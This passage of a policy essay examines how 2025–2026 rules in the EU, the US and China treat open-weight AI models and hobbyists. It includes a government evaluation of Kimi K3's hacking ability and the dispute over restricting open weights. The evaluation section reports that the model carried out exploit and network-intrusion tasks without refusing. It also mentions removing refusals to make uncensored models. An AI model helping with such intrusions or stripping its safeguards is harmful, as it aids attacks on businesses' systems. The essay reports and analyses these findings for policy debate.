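The 10²⁵ threshold dates from 2023, and more models cross it as training runs grow. In April 2026, Bertuzzi expected tens of models to cross it within months and reported that the Commission had not committed to updating it, although experts and EU governments had asked it to (*AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, 2026). A review of the threshold was among the Commission's priorities for the year, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). Raising the threshold would free some open-weight developers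 from testing duties. If it stays at 10²⁵, those duties would eventually apply to developers whose models are well behind the frontier.

Agents got less attention. An April copy of a European Commission help page described the Commission's thinking on them as "only preliminary". In July the Commission adopted guidelines under which an agent that deals with people must disclose that it is artificial and on whose behalf it is acting. This would apply, for example, to an OpenClaw agent that emails a client from its owner's account. The Act's general exemption for open-source systems doesn't cover this duty. The duty falls on the system's provider, but it is unclear who that is when volunteers write the software and each user configures it.

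### American rules, most of them voluntary

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It also led the Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration to study open weights. In July 2024 the agency advised the government to monitor the risks and build its ability to respond, but not to restrict open weights for now. It judged that there was too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently.

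President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. Earlier that month, the Biden administration had issued an export rule that covered the weights of the most advanced closed models but exempted published weights. The Commerce Department began withdrawing the rule on 13 May, according to *The Open Weight Paradox*.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, about 140 times the total for the 8-billion-parameter example. Developers must publish basic information about such models and report critical safety incidents. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework. The law has no exemption for open weights. Fine-tuning counts toward the total, but a person who modifies someone else's model is covered only if their own work uses that much computing, which no volunteer can afford.

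Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 told federal agencies to create a voluntary framework for reviewing models before release, and ordered a classified process for measuring the models' hacking abilities. Ten days later, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality, so it switched the models off for everyone (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*).

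Anthropic later restored access, but the episode shows how much control a government can have over a closed model. The same letter to the developer of an open-weight model would not have stopped people from running existing copies. Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of open-weight models if officials apply them at the right chokepoints.

On 29 September several large companies signed the White House accord, a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) names six that agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. The accord places no obligations on hobbyists, but it may affect what they can download, because all six companies except Anthropic have published open weights (SpaceX through xAI, which it acquired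 in February 2026) and Nvidia is buying Hugging Face.

### The Kimi K3 evaluation

Moonshot began offering Kimi K3 through its own service on 16 July 2026 and promised to publish the weights by 27 July. Between those dates, the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) jointly tested the model's hacking abilities. CAISI (2026) published the results on 23 July.

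One test, ExploitBench, gave each model 41 known vulnerabilities in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and measured how far it got toward a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32%, and GLM-5.2, previously the strongest open-weight model at hacking, scored 24%. The leading American models averaged 76.2%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The American models were able to run any code on the target in an average of 20 of the 41 tasks, while Kimi K3 was not able to in any.

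The other test was a simulated company network with about 20 machines. A complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, and the two best closed models in six and seven. Because Kimi K3 had only ten attempts, its true success rate could be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%.

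CAISI concludes that Kimi K3 can attack small, poorly defended business systems by itself if someone directs it to and gives it initial access. The simulated network was easier to attack than a real one in some respects, because it had no defenders and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms.

Kimi K3 attempted all of these attacks despite its safeguards. The evaluators had switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, so the comparison shows which models are most capable. An ordinary attacker might still get more help from Kimi K3 than from a stronger closed model that blocks the request. The original gpt-oss did not refuse OpenAI's security tasks either, so an uncensored version may add little for hacking.

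The agencies tested Kimi K3 before its weights were public, so they couldn't measure what fine-tuning would add. They also had no say over the release, and Moonshot published the weights on schedule, four days after the results came out. At 2.8 trillion parameters, the model is far too large for a home computer, so most hobbyists can use it only by renting servers or paying a company to run it.

### The dispute over limiting open weights

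Kimi K3 also started a political dispute. On 21 July the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, threatened sanctions on foreign developers that had "stolen" from American companies through distillation. The next day, *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (Axios, 2026) reported that the two companies shared concerns about the safety of open models. Critics including David Sacks, a Trump adviser, warned of regulatory capture, in which safety rules end up protecting the largest companies from competition.

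On 24 July Nvidia published the open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which urged the US government not to restrict open weights. It had 25 signatories at first and eventually more than 150. The first group included several companies with ties to the hobbyist community, including Hugging Face, Black Forest Labs, Arcee (which brought in the developer of mergekit) and Andreessen Horowitz (which paid for computing for one of Hartford's uncensored models). OpenAI and Google signed within days, leaving Anthropic as the main holdout.

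The letter concedes that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", for example that modified versions are hard to trace. It argues that defenders need models as capable as the attackers', that outsiders can find flaws in models they can inspect, and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. Nvidia has a commercial interest in the spread of open models because it sells the chips people use to run them. Anthropic, which has released no open models, also has a commercial interest, in closed ones.

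Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied on 27 July that the company "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". In the statement, Anthropic calls open-weights models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". Amodei argues that barring American businesses from using Chinese models would protect AI companies from competition but would not stop criminals, who are unlikely to be legitimate businesses. He wants tighter controls on chip sales to China, action against industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

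Masnick (2026), in the Techdirt article *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, replied that Anthropic "just wants to ban everything that makes them good". He regards distillation as a form of learning, and considers it hypocritical for companies that trained on other people's books to call it theft. He also doubts that Moonshot could have distilled Kimi K3 from Fable 5, which had only recently come out. He argues that if the US restricts open models, developers elsewhere will build on Chinese ones, which will then become the standard.

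Masnick's headline exaggerates, because Amodei's statement would allow open releases that pass the tests. But the measures on chips and distillation would leave Chinese companies with weaker models to release, which would affect hobbyists, since about half of new uncensored models start from Chinese ones. The Next Web also points to a tension in Anthropic's position. In June the company objected to the order on its own models partly because similar capabilities were widely available elsewhere, and the letter makes a similar argument against restricting open models.

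The effect of the mandatory tests would depend on what they measure, which Amodei doesn't specify. If testers judged each model as released, a company could get an open model through by adding refusals that a volunteer might remove the next day. If they removed the refusals first, an open model would fail at a level of ability where a closed one could pass because it is protected by monitoring and account bans. The second method is more realistic, but it would make the same rule much harder on open models than on closed ones.

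The two sides also disagree about whether wide access helps defenders more than attackers. The answer may differ between software and biology. A company can use a capable model to find and repair its own software flaws, sometimes within hours. Amodei argues that a model might help someone weaponize a virus quickly, while a defence takes years to develop and distribute. The Kimi K3 evaluation covered only hacking, so it can't settle the question for biology.

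In November the Republican chairs of two House committees took up the narrower question of whether American companies should use Chinese open-weight models. The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (November 2026) describes their report, which calls this use a security risk. The chairs want to bar the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure and to build up American alternatives. The ban would be fairly easy to enforce, because the government can check its contractors, but it would not affect volunteers or criminals. Brookings' *Why open weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* opposes broader bans, arguing that they weaken the incentive to innovate and invite retaliation.

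China may be the first to limit the supply of open-weight models. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, describe an emerging policy under which Chinese companies could release basic models freely, would need a security review for frontier models and would have to keep the most sensitive ones in China. In July, Uren (2026), in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, also reported that China was considering export restrictions. Either measure could affect hobbyists more than any American proposal, because it would apply before the weights became public.

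### Civil liberties and sovereignty

For some users, privacy matters more than price or competition. In *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom* (Journal of Democracy), Alex Gladstein, who works with the Human Rights Foundation, imagines a dissident planning a protest overnight. If she asks ChatGPT or Claude for help, the company that runs it can read her questions, and a government may demand them. She may also lack a bank card that the company accepts. A model running on her own laptop avoids both problems.

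Gladstein admits that models small enough for a phone are still too weak to run the personal agents that activists need. The strongest open models require rented servers, so users lose some privacy. His case is therefore very strong against a general ban but weaker against testing only the largest models. That distinction may not last, because abilities that need a data centre this year may run on a laptop in a few years.

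American courts could also limit what Congress does. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code because programmers use it to communicate ideas. People don't read model weights for ideas as they do source code. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but still recommends building First Amendment protections into any licensing system.

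Governments without a leading lab have another reason to want open weights, since a foreign company or government can't switch them off. Anthropic's worldwide shutdown in June showed that this worry is realistic. The Centre for Future Generations' *Towards European Open Digital Ecosystems* accepts this case for Europe but argues that it requires matching investment in safety. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) warns that free models can create a different dependency, because Chinese companies give away the weights and then sell the services around them. The weights would still work if those services stopped, but a government that had built its systems around the services might struggle to leave.

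*Beyond the Binary* (2026), which compares policy in the EU, the US, China and the UK, finds no commonly adopted standard for when a developer should release weights. It proposes matching the degree of openness to the assessed risk. Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers (2026), in *Where the Weight Lies*, question whether a government could implement a ban.

### Whether hobbyists changed any rule

Some narrow rules trace back to hobbyists. Face-swapped pornography from Reddit preceded the first deepfake laws, and China restricted OpenClaw by name in state bodies and banks. But there is no clear case of a government changing a general AI law because of something hobbyists did.

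A footnote to the Commission's 2025 guidelines explains why the Commission raised its proposed threshold for general-purpose models to 10²³ operations. Several of the smaller models it had used as examples came from non-commercial groups, such as academics and research non-profits, that trained them only for research. The Commission decided that such models were not typical of what the Act should cover. EleutherAI would fit the description of these groups, but most people on r/LocalLLaMA would not, because they alter models and seldom train one from scratch.

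The one-third threshold helps hobbyists more, but the Commission presents it as support for everyone who builds on existing models, including companies. The disclosure rule for agents appeared about six months after OpenClaw became famous, and the timing is the only evidence of a connection.

In California, open-source developers won a change to SB 1047, an earlier and stricter safety bill. They objected that nobody could shut down a model after publishing its weights, and in June 2024 the bill's author, Scott Wiener, limited the shutdown requirement to copies that the developer still controlled. Companies and investors had made the same objection, so volunteers were only partly responsible for the change. It never took effect, because Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September.
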